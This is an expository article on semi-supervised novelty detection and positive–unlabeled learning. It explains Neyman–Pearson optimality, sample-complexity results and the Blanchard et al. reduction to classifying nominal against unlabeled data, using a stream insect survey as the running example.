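# Semi-supervised novelty detection from unlabeled mixtures, and the irreducibility assumption

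## Clean data, an unlabeled mixture, and the task of finding novelties

Novelty detection means separating ordinary observations from observations of a new kind without labeled examples of the new kind. In its semi-supervised form, the learner (the person or program that builds the detector) has a clean collection of only ordinary items and an unlabeled collection in which an unknown share of the items are novelties. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) gave the problem a general statistical treatment. With two such samples, the learner can make some guarantees without any assumption about the novelties, but others are impossible without one.

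Surveys of stream insects illustrate the problem. Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by the insects that live in it. Collecting a sample takes minutes, but sorting and identifying the specimens can take hours or days, so automating the work would help. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) consider a classifier trained to recognize certain categories of insect. A fresh sample will usually contain some specimens from species that were missing from the training data. A classifier with no provision for unknown species assigns each of these to a known one, which makes the survey's counts wrong. Liu and colleagues want the system to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the specimens from unknown species. A scientist has to look at every alarm, so false alarms take up working time.

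*Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010) presents BugID, an identification system that lets users choose the threshold at which it rejects a specimen. A taxonomist can identify the rejected images later. Choosing a threshold is much easier than knowing what share of specimens from unknown species it will reject. In 2018, Liu and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could guarantee such a share under general conditions.

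### The two samples

Let P0 be the nominal distribution, the probability distribution of ordinary data. In the survey it describes the features of specimens from all the known species together. The clean sample consists of m independent draws from P0. Let P1 be the novelty distribution, which describes specimens from unknown species; no labeled sample from it exists. The unlabeled sample consists of n independent draws from the mixture

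PX = (1 − π)P0 + πP1,

where π, the novelty proportion, is the probability that a specimen from the stream is a novelty. One can picture a biased coin behind each draw. With probability π the specimen comes from P1, and otherwise it comes from P0; the learner sees the specimen but never the coin. For the purpose of building a detector, Blanchard and colleagues assume no knowledge of P0, P1, PX or π, except that π is above zero. They do not assume that novelties are rare.

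The formula requires the known species to appear in the stream in the same proportions as in the clean sample, but a reference collection holds them in whatever proportions its curators happened to gather. If mayflies make up a tenth of the collection and a third of the known insects in the stream, any method that compares the two samples will count the surplus mayflies as novelty. A detector for future use also needs future novelties to come from the same P1, an assumption that Liu and colleagues state openly. Under that assumption, their guarantee holds even if π changes between training and use.

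### Two errors, and precision

A detector is a rule f that assigns 1 (flag) or 0 (pass) to every possible observation. Its false alarm rate, R0(f) = P0(f = 1), is the share of nominal points that it flags. Its miss rate, R1(f) = P1(f = 0), is the share of novelties that it passes, and 1 − R1(f) is its detection rate. None of these depends on how common novelties are. Precision, the share of flagged points that really are novelties, does:

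precision = π(1 − R1) / [π(1 − R1) + (1 − π)R0].

Suppose that 2,000 specimens include 100 novelties, and that a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 95 novelties and 190 ordinary insects. Only one flagged specimen in three therefore belongs to an unknown species, although the detector leaves 90% of the ordinary insects unflagged.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

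Where P0 and P1 overlap, no detector can bring both error rates to zero. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, faced the same conflict in deciding when to reject a hypothesis. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and the danger to the public, so we can't settle it mathematically. But we can hold one error rate at a chosen level and make the other as small as possible. For novelty detection, this means choosing an allowed false alarm rate α and looking for the detector with the lowest miss rate among those whose false alarm rate is at most α.

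The solution uses the likelihood ratio L(x) = h1(x)/h0(x), where h0 and h1 are the densities of P0 and P1 (or plain probabilities, when the data fall into cells). This ratio measures how much likelier the observation x is among novelties than among ordinary data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector flags the points where L(x) is above a threshold k and passes those where it is below, with k set so that the false alarm rate equals α. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) gives the full statement, which includes ties. When L(x) = k, the detector flags x at random with probability (α − P0(L > k)) / P0(L = k), which brings the total false alarm rate up to α.

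To prove this, let A be the region where h1 ≥ k·h0, with P0(A) = α, and let B be any other region with P0(B) ≤ α. Outside the part they share, B has no more nominal probability than A. The novelty probability is at least k times the nominal probability in the remainder of A, and at most k times in the remainder of B. So P1(A) is at least P1(B). The proof works because the likelihood ratio h1/h0 measures the detections gained per false alarm, and A contains the points where this ratio is highest.

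An example with four cells illustrates the lemma. The cells might be four body types, with every specimen belonging to one of them. The novelty proportion is π = 0.2.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution P0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Novelty distribution P1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unlabeled mixture PX | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood ratio P1/P0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | infinite |

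Each entry of PX is 0.8 times the corresponding entry of P0 plus 0.2 times that of P1. For cell 3, this is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. With an allowance of α = 0.5, the likelihood-ratio rule first flags cell 4, which uses none of the allowance, and then cell 3, which uses all of it. The rule detects 0.6 + 0.3 = 90% of the novelties.

With α = 0.3, the rule cannot flag all of cell 3. It flags every specimen in cell 4 and those in cell 3 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which catches 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 78% of the novelties. Without randomizing, a surveyor does best by flagging cells 2 and 4, which catches 70%. Ties seldom matter with continuous measurements, but with only a few cells the loss from not randomizing can be considerable.

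### Flagging what is rare among ordinary data

The lemma requires P1, which the learner does not have. The older approach, which Blanchard and colleagues call inductive, does not need P1. It uses only the clean sample to estimate the nominal density and flags points where that density is low, on the assumption that an observation is suspicious if ordinary data rarely resemble it. Much of the literature calls this one-class classification. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (Le, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2023) describes some methods of this kind that use a sphere, an ellipse or a plane as a boundary, with the normal data on one side. These methods rely on training data that contain only, or almost only, normal cases.

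At a false alarm rate of 0.5 in the four-cell example, the low-density rule flags cells in order of increasing P0: cell 4, then cell 1, then cell 2. It catches 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 70% of the novelties, while the likelihood-ratio rule catches 90%, so its miss rate is three times as high. Two fifths of its false alarms come from cell 1, which contains no novelties. Its precision is also lower, though by a smaller factor, with novelties making up 26% of the points it flags, against 31% for the likelihood-ratio rule.

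The low-density rule is flawed because it implicitly assumes that P1, the distribution of novelties, is uniform over the region where ordinary data occur. The rule flags points where h0 is small, which are the points where 1/h0 is large. If h1 is constant, 1/h0 ranks points in the same order as h1/h0, so the low-density rule is the Neyman–Pearson rule for uniformly distributed novelties. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption without stating it, and at one point they call the approach equivalent to the assumption.

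Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary. The low-density rule is optimal at every false alarm rate whenever the likelihood ratio falls as the nominal density rises. If P1 in the example were (0.1, 0.12, 0.15, 0.63), then among the first three cells, novelties would be somewhat more common where ordinary specimens are more common. But the likelihood ratios in those cells would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the rule would still take the cells in the right order.

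This is of limited help, because the clean sample contains no evidence about whether the order is right. A wrong order can make the rule miss every novelty. If all the novelties fell in cell 3, the low-density rule with an allowance of 0.5 would catch none of them, and the likelihood-ratio rule would catch them all. Uniformity also depends on the scale of measurement. Novelties spread evenly over body length are not spread evenly over its logarithm, so a surveyor who switches from one to the other changes which specimens count as rare. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because the change of scale multiplies h0 and h1 by the same factor.

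Neyman and Pearson had already faced this difficulty in a more general form. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand doubted that a small probability under a hypothesis could ever count against it. They agreed with him when only one hypothesis is considered, because every exact value on a continuous scale has probability zero, so improbability alone cannot distinguish one value from another. They drew several regions with equal probability under the hypothesis and pointed out that there is no basis for choosing among them until an alternative is considered. A learner with only clean data has no alternative to consider, so it has to assume something about the novelties. Assuming that they are uniformly distributed is a reasonable default when nothing better is available, and Blanchard and colleagues do so for the case in which the unlabeled sample contains no novelties. The low-density rule still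 controls the false alarm rate, which depends only on P0.

### From known distributions to finite samples

*Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018), a paper on neural-network detectors, ranks the situations a learner can face. In the best, the learner knows both densities and can threshold their ratio. In the "second best", it has labeled examples of both kinds, so the task becomes ordinary classification. When examples replace the densities, statisticians call the problem Neyman–Pearson classification. In *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) define it as learning from data a rule, out of a fixed set of candidates, that minimizes the miss rate subject to a limit on the false alarm rate. They measure the learner's performance by its excess miss rate, the difference between the miss rate of the rule it picks and that of the best rule in the set that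 meets the limit.

Finite samples vary by chance, so the strongest guarantee available to a learner is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the error is at most ε, provided that the sample exceeds a stated size. For example, if the surveyor wants to measure a single detector's false alarm rate to within ε, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) clean specimens are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738 specimens for any P0. A guarantee that holds for every distribution is called distribution-free.

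Choosing among many detectors takes more data, because some bad candidates will look good by chance. The amount needed depends more on the candidates' flexibility than on their number, and the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures that flexibility. A set of detectors shatters a group of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some detector in the set produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the set can shatter. Detectors that flag every specimen above some length have VC dimension 1, since none of them can flag the shorter of two specimens without flagging the longer. The sixteen possible detectors on four cells have VC dimension 4.

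Kalan and Kpotufe showed how the excess miss rate depends on the flexibility of the set of classifiers, measured by its VC dimension d. For any set with d at least 3, and α below one half, even the best learner has a worst-case excess miss rate of order √(d/N), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of labeled novelties. This is true even if the learner knows P0 exactly. Halving the excess therefore takes about four times as many labeled novelties, and the stream survey has none.

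### One set of symbols

The papers in this field use different letters for the same quantities, as the following table shows. A dash means that the paper's basic formulation does not use the quantity.

| Work | Nominal distribution | Novelty distribution | Mixture | Share of novelties | Allowed false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | P0 | P1 | PX | π | α |
| Liu and colleagues | D0 | Da | Dm | α | – |
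| Le and colleagues | p_p | p_n | p | π_n | – |
| *Novelty Detection with GAN* | p_data | p_novel | written out in full | π | α |
| Rigollet and Tong | P− | P+ | – | p | α |
| Kalan and Kpotufe | μ0 | μ1 | – | – | α |

The most confusing symbol is α, which Liu and colleagues use for the share of novelties and most others use for the permitted false alarm rate, its meaning here. Papers on estimating the share often write κ for 1 − π, the nominal part of the mixture. The word "positive" can also confuse. In learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning, the positive class is the one with labeled examples, which in this setting is the nominal class, whereas in hypothesis testing a positive result usually means an alarm.

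### Three questions for the unlabeled sample

The surveyor has the unlabeled mixture instead of labeled novelties, and can ask three questions about it: which specimens to flag, how many specimens in the mixture belong to unknown species, and what share of those the detector catches. Each question requires different information to answer.

The learner needs only the specimens' ranking by likelihood ratio to decide which ones to flag. A classifier that separates nominal from unlabeled data can recover this ranking without any assumption about P1. The number of novelties depends on π, which even unlimited data cannot determine unless P1 is irreducible, meaning that it is not itself a mixture that includes P0.

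The share caught depends on π as well. Any detector flags a fraction PX(f = 1) = (1 − π)R0 + π(1 − R1) of the mixture, so

detection rate = [PX(f = 1) − (1 − π)R0] / π.

The learner can observe that the detector for cells 3 and 4 flags 58% of the mixture and 50% of the nominal data. With π = 0.2, the formula gives (0.58 − 0.40)/0.2, or 90%. A surveyor who believed π was 0.4 would compute (0.58 − 0.30)/0.4, or 70%, from the same observations. Liu and colleagues therefore base their guarantee on a user-supplied upper bound on the share of novelties.

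## 1998–2008: The first theory of learning from positive and unlabeled examples

More than a decade before Blanchard and colleagues wrote about novelty detection, computer scientists were studying a learner with one clean and one unlabeled sample. They called the task learning from positive and unlabeled examples, the positive ones being the ordinary specimens of the stream survey. Most of this work aims at a low overall error, which is the probability of a wrong verdict on a random specimen from the mixture:

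err(f) = πR1(f) + (1 − π)R0(f).

The formula contains π, which the learner does not know. How much this matters depends mainly on whether some detector in the candidate set makes no errors.

### Which classes are learnable

In the PAC model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, the learner has a set of candidate regions, called the concept class, and one of them is the true region of positive examples. A class is learnable if some algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for it using data and computing time that grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

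Positive examples alone are usually not enough for this, because they cannot rule out a region that covers every possible specimen. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, showed that the learner needs extra information about the distribution, and defined a version of the PAC model in which unlabeled examples supply it. He proved that two standard classes, k-DNF and k-decision lists, are learnable in this version. A k-DNF rule accepts a specimen if it meets at least one of several conditions, each combining at most k yes/no features. A k-decision list checks such conditions in order and returns the label attached to the first one that holds.

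Denis also worked with statistical queries, a model due to Michael Kearns in which an algorithm sees no individual examples and only asks for estimates of probabilities. Many ordinary programs need nothing more. A program that grows a decision tree, for instance, needs the share of specimens that have gills and are ordinary, and the share that have gills and are novel. Neither sample gives both shares, but the two together do if the learner knows π. For any property A,

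Pr(A and ordinary) = (1 − π)P0(A),

Pr(A and novel) = PX(A) − (1 − π)P0(A).

Cell 3 of the four-cell example contains 46% of the mixture and 50% of the nominal data. With π = 0.2, the second formula gives 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06, so 6% of all stream specimens are novelties that fall in cell 3.

Denis, Gilleron and Letouzey (2005), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, turned this into a general conversion. Any class that is learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from queries about the positive and the unlabeled data, provided the algorithm can find a lower bound on the weight of the positive class (here 1 − π) in polynomial time. The algorithm does not need to know the exact weight in advance. In an earlier version of the work, from 2000, it guesses the weight using a hypothesis test. The 2005 paper also adapts C4.5, a decision-tree program, to positive and unlabeled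 data. It leaves open the case where positive examples are very rare in the mixture. This is common in document search, where the topic of interest may be a tiny part of the collection, but in a stream survey it would mean that nearly every insect belonged to an unknown species.

### Pass every clean specimen and as few others as possible

Liu, Lee and colleagues (not the group behind the 2018 guarantee for open categories) found a rule that doesn't need the weight, in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* (2002). They wanted to pick out the papers on one subject from a large mixed collection, using only examples of that subject. Among the hypotheses that contain every positive example, their rule chooses the one that contains the fewest unlabeled points. The surveyor would consider only detectors that pass every clean specimen, and choose the one that flags the most specimens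 from the stream.

Rewriting the error in terms of what the learner can observe shows why this is sensible. A detector passes a fraction PX(f = 0) = πR1 + (1 − π)(1 − R0) of the mixture. Solving for πR1 and substituting gives

err(f) = PX(f = 0) − (1 − π) + 2(1 − π)R0(f).

The middle term is the same for every detector, and the last one is zero when the false alarm rate is zero. So among detectors that never flag an ordinary specimen, the one that passes the smallest part of the mixture has the lowest error, whatever π is.

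The theorem assumes that some detector f* in the candidate set makes no errors, which theorists call the realizable case, and that the clean sample comes from P0. If the set has VC dimension d, there is a constant M such that samples of size

M · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

each are enough for the rule to have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu, Lee and colleagues left their proof out of the published paper for lack of space. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, give one that has two steps.

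First, with high probability, every detector in the set with a false alarm rate of ε or more flags at least one specimen in a clean sample of the stated size. The rule discards all of these detectors, so the detector f that it chooses has a false alarm rate below ε. The sample size grows with 1/ε because one flagged clean specimen is enough to eliminate a detector. Measuring the false alarm rate to within ε, using Hoeffding's inequality, would require a sample size that grows with 1/ε².

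The second step uses the unlabeled sample. Since f* passes every clean specimen, the rule could have chosen it, so f passes no more unlabeled specimens than f* does. Suppose the unlabeled sample contains 1,900 ordinary specimens and 100 novelties. Then f* passes exactly 1,900. If f flags 8 of the ordinary specimens, it passes the other 1,892, so it can pass at most 8 novelties before its total exceeds 1,900. Therefore, if f flags few ordinary specimens, it also misses few novelties, and proving this does not require knowing π.

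But a detector with a low overall error can still have a high miss rate. An error of at most ε implies only that the miss rate is at most ε/π. If 5% of the specimens are novelties, a detector with an error of 5% may miss every one of them. To be sure of missing at most one novelty in twenty, the surveyor needs ε = 0.0025. For d = 4 and δ = 0.05, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.0025 raises the required sample from about 300M to about 10,800M. The surveyor also needs at least a lower bound on π to choose ε.

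The other limitation is the assumption of an exact fit, which requires that no kind of specimen be sometimes ordinary and sometimes novel. In the four-cell example, cells 2 and 3 contain both ordinary and novel specimens, and the rule flags only cell 4. With π = 0.2, this detector has the lowest error, 8%. If π were 0.7, its error would be 28%, and flagging cell 3 as well would reduce the error to 22%. Once the best detector has false alarms, the term 2(1 − π)R0 is no longer zero, and the learner needs π to weigh false alarms against misses.

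Liu, Lee and colleagues handled this case by letting the user choose a recall, the share of positive points that the detector should pass. The rule then passes as few unlabeled points as it can while passing that share of the clean sample. This fixes the allowed false alarm rate at α = 1 − recall, so the rule again does not depend on π. Their second theorem shows that, with large enough samples, the recall is close to the target and the shortfall in precision is bounded. Blanchard and colleagues later pointed out that these bounds do not imply consistency, meaning convergence to the best possible performance as the samples grow.

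Liu, Lee and colleagues used neither rule in practice, because the optimization is hard and it is difficult to know in advance which recall will give a good classifier. For their experiments on 30 document collections, they used a heuristic based on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the words in a document as independent.

### Labeling at random

A yes/no verdict is less useful to a surveyor than the probability that a specimen is ordinary. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to get this probability from an ordinary classifier. They imagine a single collection in which someone has labeled some of the positive items and left everything else unlabeled. Their basic assumption, "selected completely at random", is that each positive item has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its features. Novelties never get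 one. Hence

Pr(labeled | x) = Pr(ordinary | x) · Pr(labeled | ordinary, x) = c · Pr(ordinary | x).

Any classifier that produces accurate probabilities can estimate the left-hand side, g(x), if it is trained with labeled and unlabeled items as the two classes. Dividing g(x) by c then gives the probability that x is ordinary. A learner who only wants to rank the specimens can skip the division, since it does not change their order.

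Elkan and Noto estimate c from points that are certain to be positive, where Pr(ordinary | x) = 1 and therefore g(x) = c. They prefer to average g over a held-out set of labeled items. In a simulation with 500 positive points, 1,000 negative points and c = 0.2, they obtained an estimate of 0.1928 from 20 labeled points. A fraction c(1 − π) of the whole collection has labels, so dividing that fraction by c gives the share of positives, 1 − π.

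The derivation's weak point is that it sets Pr(ordinary | x) to 1 for every labeled x, since a labeled item is positive. A labeled specimen is ordinary, but others with the same features may not be. In the four-cell example with c = 0.25, only 87% of the specimens in cell 3 are ordinary, so g is about 0.217 there. The average of g over labeled specimens is 0.228, which gives an estimate of 12% for π instead of 20%, and more data will not correct the error. Elkan and Noto also considered estimating c by the largest value of g. That would be correct in this example, because cell 1 contains no novelties and g is exactly 0.25 there. This estimator needs only one region where every specimen is ordinary, but it depends on a single observation, and they preferred the average because it varies less from sample to sample.

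The method also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled items come from a single draw. A museum's reference collection and a fresh stream sample are separate draws, which Elkan and Noto call the case-control scenario. The relative size of the two samples then depends on the collectors' effort and gives no information about π. Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the share of positives cannot be identified in this scenario, and Blanchard and colleagues object that assuming a single draw is unrealistic in many applications.

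The sampling scheme matters less than this exchange suggests, however. A single draw determines only the product c(1 − π), so a larger c with a smaller 1 − π would fit the data equally well. The two factors can be separated if some points are certainly ordinary, but then separate samples are also enough. The novelty density is zero at those points, so dividing the mixture density by the nominal density there gives 1 − π. In cell 1, this is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

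Elkan and Noto applied their theory to a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. They had 2,453 positive records and 4,906 unlabeled ones from a general protein database, of which they expected about 10% to be positive. Checking by hand had turned up 348, or 7%. One of their two methods enters each unlabeled record twice in the training data, once as a positive with weight

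w(x) = ((1 − c)/c) · g(x)/(1 − g(x)),

which is the probability that an unlabeled record is positive, and once as a negative with weight 1 − w(x). Both methods performed better than the biased support vector machine, the strongest earlier method they knew of. Strictly, the samples were of the case-control kind, as they acknowledged.

Labeling at random is a strong assumption. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), argue that most positive and unlabeled data violate it, because people label the items that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. A museum, for example, may well prefer large, undamaged insects. In that case c varies with x, and dividing g by a single constant does not give the right probability.

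### How much data any method needs

Theorists had few guarantees for an unknown π until recently. Mansouri and Ben-David knew of only two earlier results of this kind, one of them the exact-fit theorem of 2002. They work with separate samples and give both upper bounds and lower bounds, the latter applying to every algorithm. The table gives the order of the sample sizes, without constants. "Exact fit" means some detector in the set makes no errors.

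| Assumptions | Novelty proportion π | Clean points | Unlabeled points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, clean sample from P0 | unknown | enough: (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε; necessary: (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | enough: (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε; necessary: (q + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Exact fit, biased clean sample | unknown | enough: (d ln(1/(rε)) + ln(1/δ))/(rε); necessary: (d + ln(1/δ))/(rε) | enough: (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε |
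| No exact fit, clean sample from P0 | known to be 1/2 | enough: (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²; necessary: (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | the same as for clean points |
| No exact fit, clean sample from P0 | unknown | no number is enough | no number is enough |

With an exact fit, the number of clean points needed cannot be much lower than in the 2002 theorem. The proof uses an example with one common kind of specimen, which is ordinary, and d − 1 rare kinds, each of which may be ordinary or novel. Each rare kind appears in the stream equally often whether it is ordinary or novel, so the unlabeled sample doesn't help the learner decide which it is. The learner can recognize an ordinary rare kind only by finding it in the clean sample, so it has to collect clean specimens until most of the ordinary rare kinds have appeared.

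For unlabeled points, the lower bound depends on the claw number q. This is the largest number such that, in arbitrarily large groups of points, the candidate detectors can flag any q points and pass all the others. If exactly one of a thousand kinds of insect is novel, a hundred clean specimens leave at least 900 kinds unseen, with nothing to distinguish the novel kind from the rest. An unlabeled sample in which a fifth of the specimens belong to one unseen kind would quickly reveal the novel kind. The claw number never exceeds the VC dimension d and can be well below it. Detectors that draw a straight line through a plot of two measurements have d = 3 and q = 1, so there is still a gap between the number of unlabeled points that is necessary and the number known to be enough. Some sets of detectors need no unlabeled data. If every novelty is longer than every ordinary insect, the surveyor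 can set the threshold at the length of the longest clean specimen.

Bekker and her co-authors worried about the kind of bias in the table's second row. Here r measures how badly the collection underrepresents any group of ordinary specimens. Mayflies are a tenth of the collection but a third of the stream's known insects, so r = 0.3 if the collection is otherwise representative. The surveyor needs somewhat more than three times as many clean specimens, but can use the 2002 rule unchanged. That rule requires every sizable group of ordinary insects to appear in the collection but does not compare how common the groups are, so it still works despite the surplus mayflies in the stream.

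Learning is harder when the collection includes kinds of ordinary insects that never occur in the stream, because these insects can rule out a detector that would be perfect for the stream. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the total number of specimens may then have to grow exponentially with the number of measurements, even for a set of detectors with VC dimension 1. Their algorithm for this case first discards clean specimens that resemble nothing in the unlabeled sample.

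If no detector fits exactly, a single clean specimen no longer rules one out, because even the best detector may flag some ordinary insects. The learner has to compare error rates, and halving ε takes about four times as much data, even if the learner knows that π is exactly one half. The matching upper bound comes from earlier work on loss functions for positive and unlabeled data.

If π is also unknown, the task becomes impossible in general. To prove this, suppose that all insects look the same, and that 20% of them are novelties in one stream and 80% in another. In each stream, both samples consist of copies of the same point, so a learner can't tell the streams apart. If it passes everything, its error is 0.2 in the first stream and 0.8 in the second. If it flags everything, these errors are reversed. Either way, its error in one of the streams is four times the lowest possible. In general,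 this factor is the larger of π and 1 − π divided by the smaller. Here P1 is identical to P0, which is the most extreme way for irreducibility to fail.

Mansouri and Ben-David also show that a learner can always get within this factor, apart from sampling error. The algorithm minimizes

(share of unlabeled points passed) + γ · (share of clean points flagged),

and sets γ = 1 when nothing is known about π. The guarantee is weak when novelties are rare. At π = 0.05 the factor is 19, while a detector that passes everything has an error of only 5%, so the guarantee is of use only if the best detector's error is below about 0.26%. A rough idea of π helps a great deal. By the rewritten error formula, the ideal γ is 2(1 − π). If the true value of 1 − π is 0.8 and the surveyor's guess is 0.75, the factor falls to 1.14.

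### Choosing which specimens to check

All these results assume that the clean sample is given. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) let the learner build it by choosing specimens from the stream and sending them to an expert who can recognize only known species. If a specimen is ordinary, the expert confirms this with probability ω. The expert gives no answer when the specimen is a novelty, or when it is an ordinary insect that the expert fails to place, so the lack of an answer doesn't tell the learner which it is.

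When π is known, the algorithm first drops every detector that passes noticeably more than a fraction 1 − π of the stream. It then sends the expert only specimens on which the remaining detectors disagree. Each time the expert confirms that a specimen is ordinary, the algorithm eliminates the detectors that flag it. It stops when the remaining detectors disagree on at most a fraction ε of the mixture. The initial cut serves the same purpose as counting unlabeled points in the 2002 rule. A detector that passes no more than 1 − π of the mixture must wrongly flag at least as many ordinary specimens as it misses novelties, so confirmations of ordinary specimens are enough to control both kinds of error.

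The number of queries is at most of order

ln(1/ε) · θ² · (d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much more of the mixture the candidate detectors disagree on as they spread out from any one detector. For length thresholds, it is 2. Since ε appears only inside logarithms, halving the error takes relatively few extra queries, whereas a surveyor who checks specimens at random would have to check about twice as many as before.

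If π is unknown, the algorithm searches for it by bisection. When its upper limit on the ordinary share is too generous, the disputed region contains few ordinary specimens and confirmations become rare, which is the signal to lower the limit. To judge what counts as rare, the algorithm first has to estimate ω to within a factor of two. It does so by finding specimens that every plausible detector passes and recording how often the expert confirms them. The bisection leaves the order of the bound above unchanged, but estimating ω adds a term of order

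θ · (d ln(θ/(1 − π)) + ln(1/δ)) / ((1 − π)²ω),

which does not depend on ε and is modest when most of the stream is ordinary.

Both bounds assume an exact fit, a constant ω and a continuous distribution, in which no observation occurs twice. The four body types violate the last condition. In this model the expert's response to an observation never changes, so if the expert is silent about cell 3, querying it again is useless, and the learner cannot find out whether nearly half of the stream is ordinary. Mansouri and colleagues leave open the case of discrete data, the case of no exact fit, and whether θ² can be reduced to θ.

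## 2009–2010: Detection by classifying nominal against unlabeled data

Elkan and Noto had trained a classifier to tell labeled items from unlabeled ones, but they derived their method from class probabilities, which depend on π. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, derived a similar procedure from hypothesis testing and did not need π. Their method treats the clean sample and the unlabeled sample as two classes. Among detectors with a false alarm rate of at most α, it aims to select the one that flags the largest part of the unlabeled mixture. Blanchard and colleagues extended the theory in 2010 and tested it on 18 data sets. Their central result is that this detector also misses the fewest novelties, whatever the distribution of the novelties.

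### One ranking for two problems

Let hX be the density of the mixture PX. Dividing the mixture formula by the nominal density h0 gives

hX(x)/h0(x) = (1 − π) + π · h1(x)/h0(x).

The learner can estimate the left side because it has samples from both PX and P0. The right side contains the likelihood ratio h1/h0, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires but the learner cannot estimate directly. Multiplying a ratio by a positive number and adding a constant preserves its ordering of the specimens, so the two ratios rank them identically for any π above zero.

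The surveyor also needs a threshold, which she sets by working down the ranking until she has flagged a share α of the clean specimens. A test's false alarm rate depends only on P0, so it is the same whether the alternative is P1 or PX. The best test of P0 against PX at level α is therefore also the best test of P0 against P1 at level α.

In the four-cell example with π = 0.2, the ratios are as follows.

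| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1/P0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | infinite |
| PX/P0 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.92 | infinite |

With an allowance of 0.5, the surveyor flags cells 4 and 3 using either row, which catches 90% of the novelties. Cell 3 is rarer in the stream than in the clean collection, since its ratio is below 1, but it ranks above cells 1 and 2 because novelties offset more of its loss. A single novelty in cell 3 would look ordinary, so only a comparison of whole samples can reveal that novelties are common there. The low-density rule flags that cell last.

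Between cells 1 and 3, the likelihood ratio (first row) rises by 0.6, while the observable ratio (second row) rises by only 0.12. Both ratios rank the cells in the same order, but a learner with finite samples has to recover that order from the smaller differences in the second row.

Smola, Song and Teo (2009) addressed the same setting at the same conference in *Relative Novelty Detection*. They started from the observation that low density depends on the underlying measure of the space, so which points have low density can change when a surveyor switches from body length to its logarithm. They proposed a kernel method that judges density relative to a reference sample. In practice this reference was a contaminated sample, as pointed out by Blanchard and colleagues, whose own work concerned a reduction that any classification algorithm could use.

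### Theorem 1: from the surrogate problem to the real one

The argument from densities compares all possible detectors. In practice, a learning algorithm chooses from a limited set and finds only an approximate solution, so we need to know how an error in the surrogate problem, classifying nominal against unlabeled data, affects the miss rate.

Let RX(f) = PX(f = 0) be the share of the mixture that a detector passes. Let R1* be the lowest miss rate in the set among detectors with a false alarm rate of at most α, and let RX* be the lowest value of RX among the same detectors. The excess losses are L1(f) = R1(f) − R1* and LX(f) = RX(f) − RX*. Theorem 1 assumes that π is above zero and that some detector f* in the set has miss rate R1* and a false alarm rate of exactly α. Then the detectors that minimize RX within the allowance are the ones that achieve R1* and use the whole allowance. Moreover,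 any detector with R0(f) ≤ α + ε satisfies

L1(f) ≤ [LX(f) + (1 − π)ε] / π.

The proof starts from the identity

RX(f) = πR1(f) + (1 − π)(1 − R0(f)).

For every detector within the allowance, R1 is at least R1* and 1 − R0 is at least 1 − α. Hence RX is at least πR1* + (1 − π)(1 − α). The detector f* reaches this value, so it equals RX*, and another detector can reach it only by matching f* on both error rates. Subtracting RX* from the identity gives

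LX(f) = πL1(f) − (1 − π)(R0(f) − α).

Solving for L1 and replacing R0 − α by its upper limit ε gives the bound.

The condition on f* matters because the surrogate problem counts every stream specimen a detector flags as a success, including ordinary ones. Suppose α is 0.5 and the set contains only two detectors, one for cell 4 and one for cells 1 and 2. The first flags 12% of the mixture and catches 60% of the novelties, while the second flags 42% and catches 10%. A learner that maximizes the flagged share picks the second, because the first flags no ordinary specimens even though α allows it to flag some.

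Randomization removes the problem. If the learner may also flag every specimen with some probability, it can toss a fair coin to decide whether to flag everything or use the cell 4 detector. This rule uses the full allowance, flags 56% of the mixture and catches 80% of the novelties, so it now comes out ahead in the surrogate comparison. Blanchard and colleagues prove that limited mixing of this kind is always enough, apart from a technicality about whether some detector exactly attains the minimum. With continuous data, common sets such as linear classifiers and decision trees usually meet the condition without randomization.

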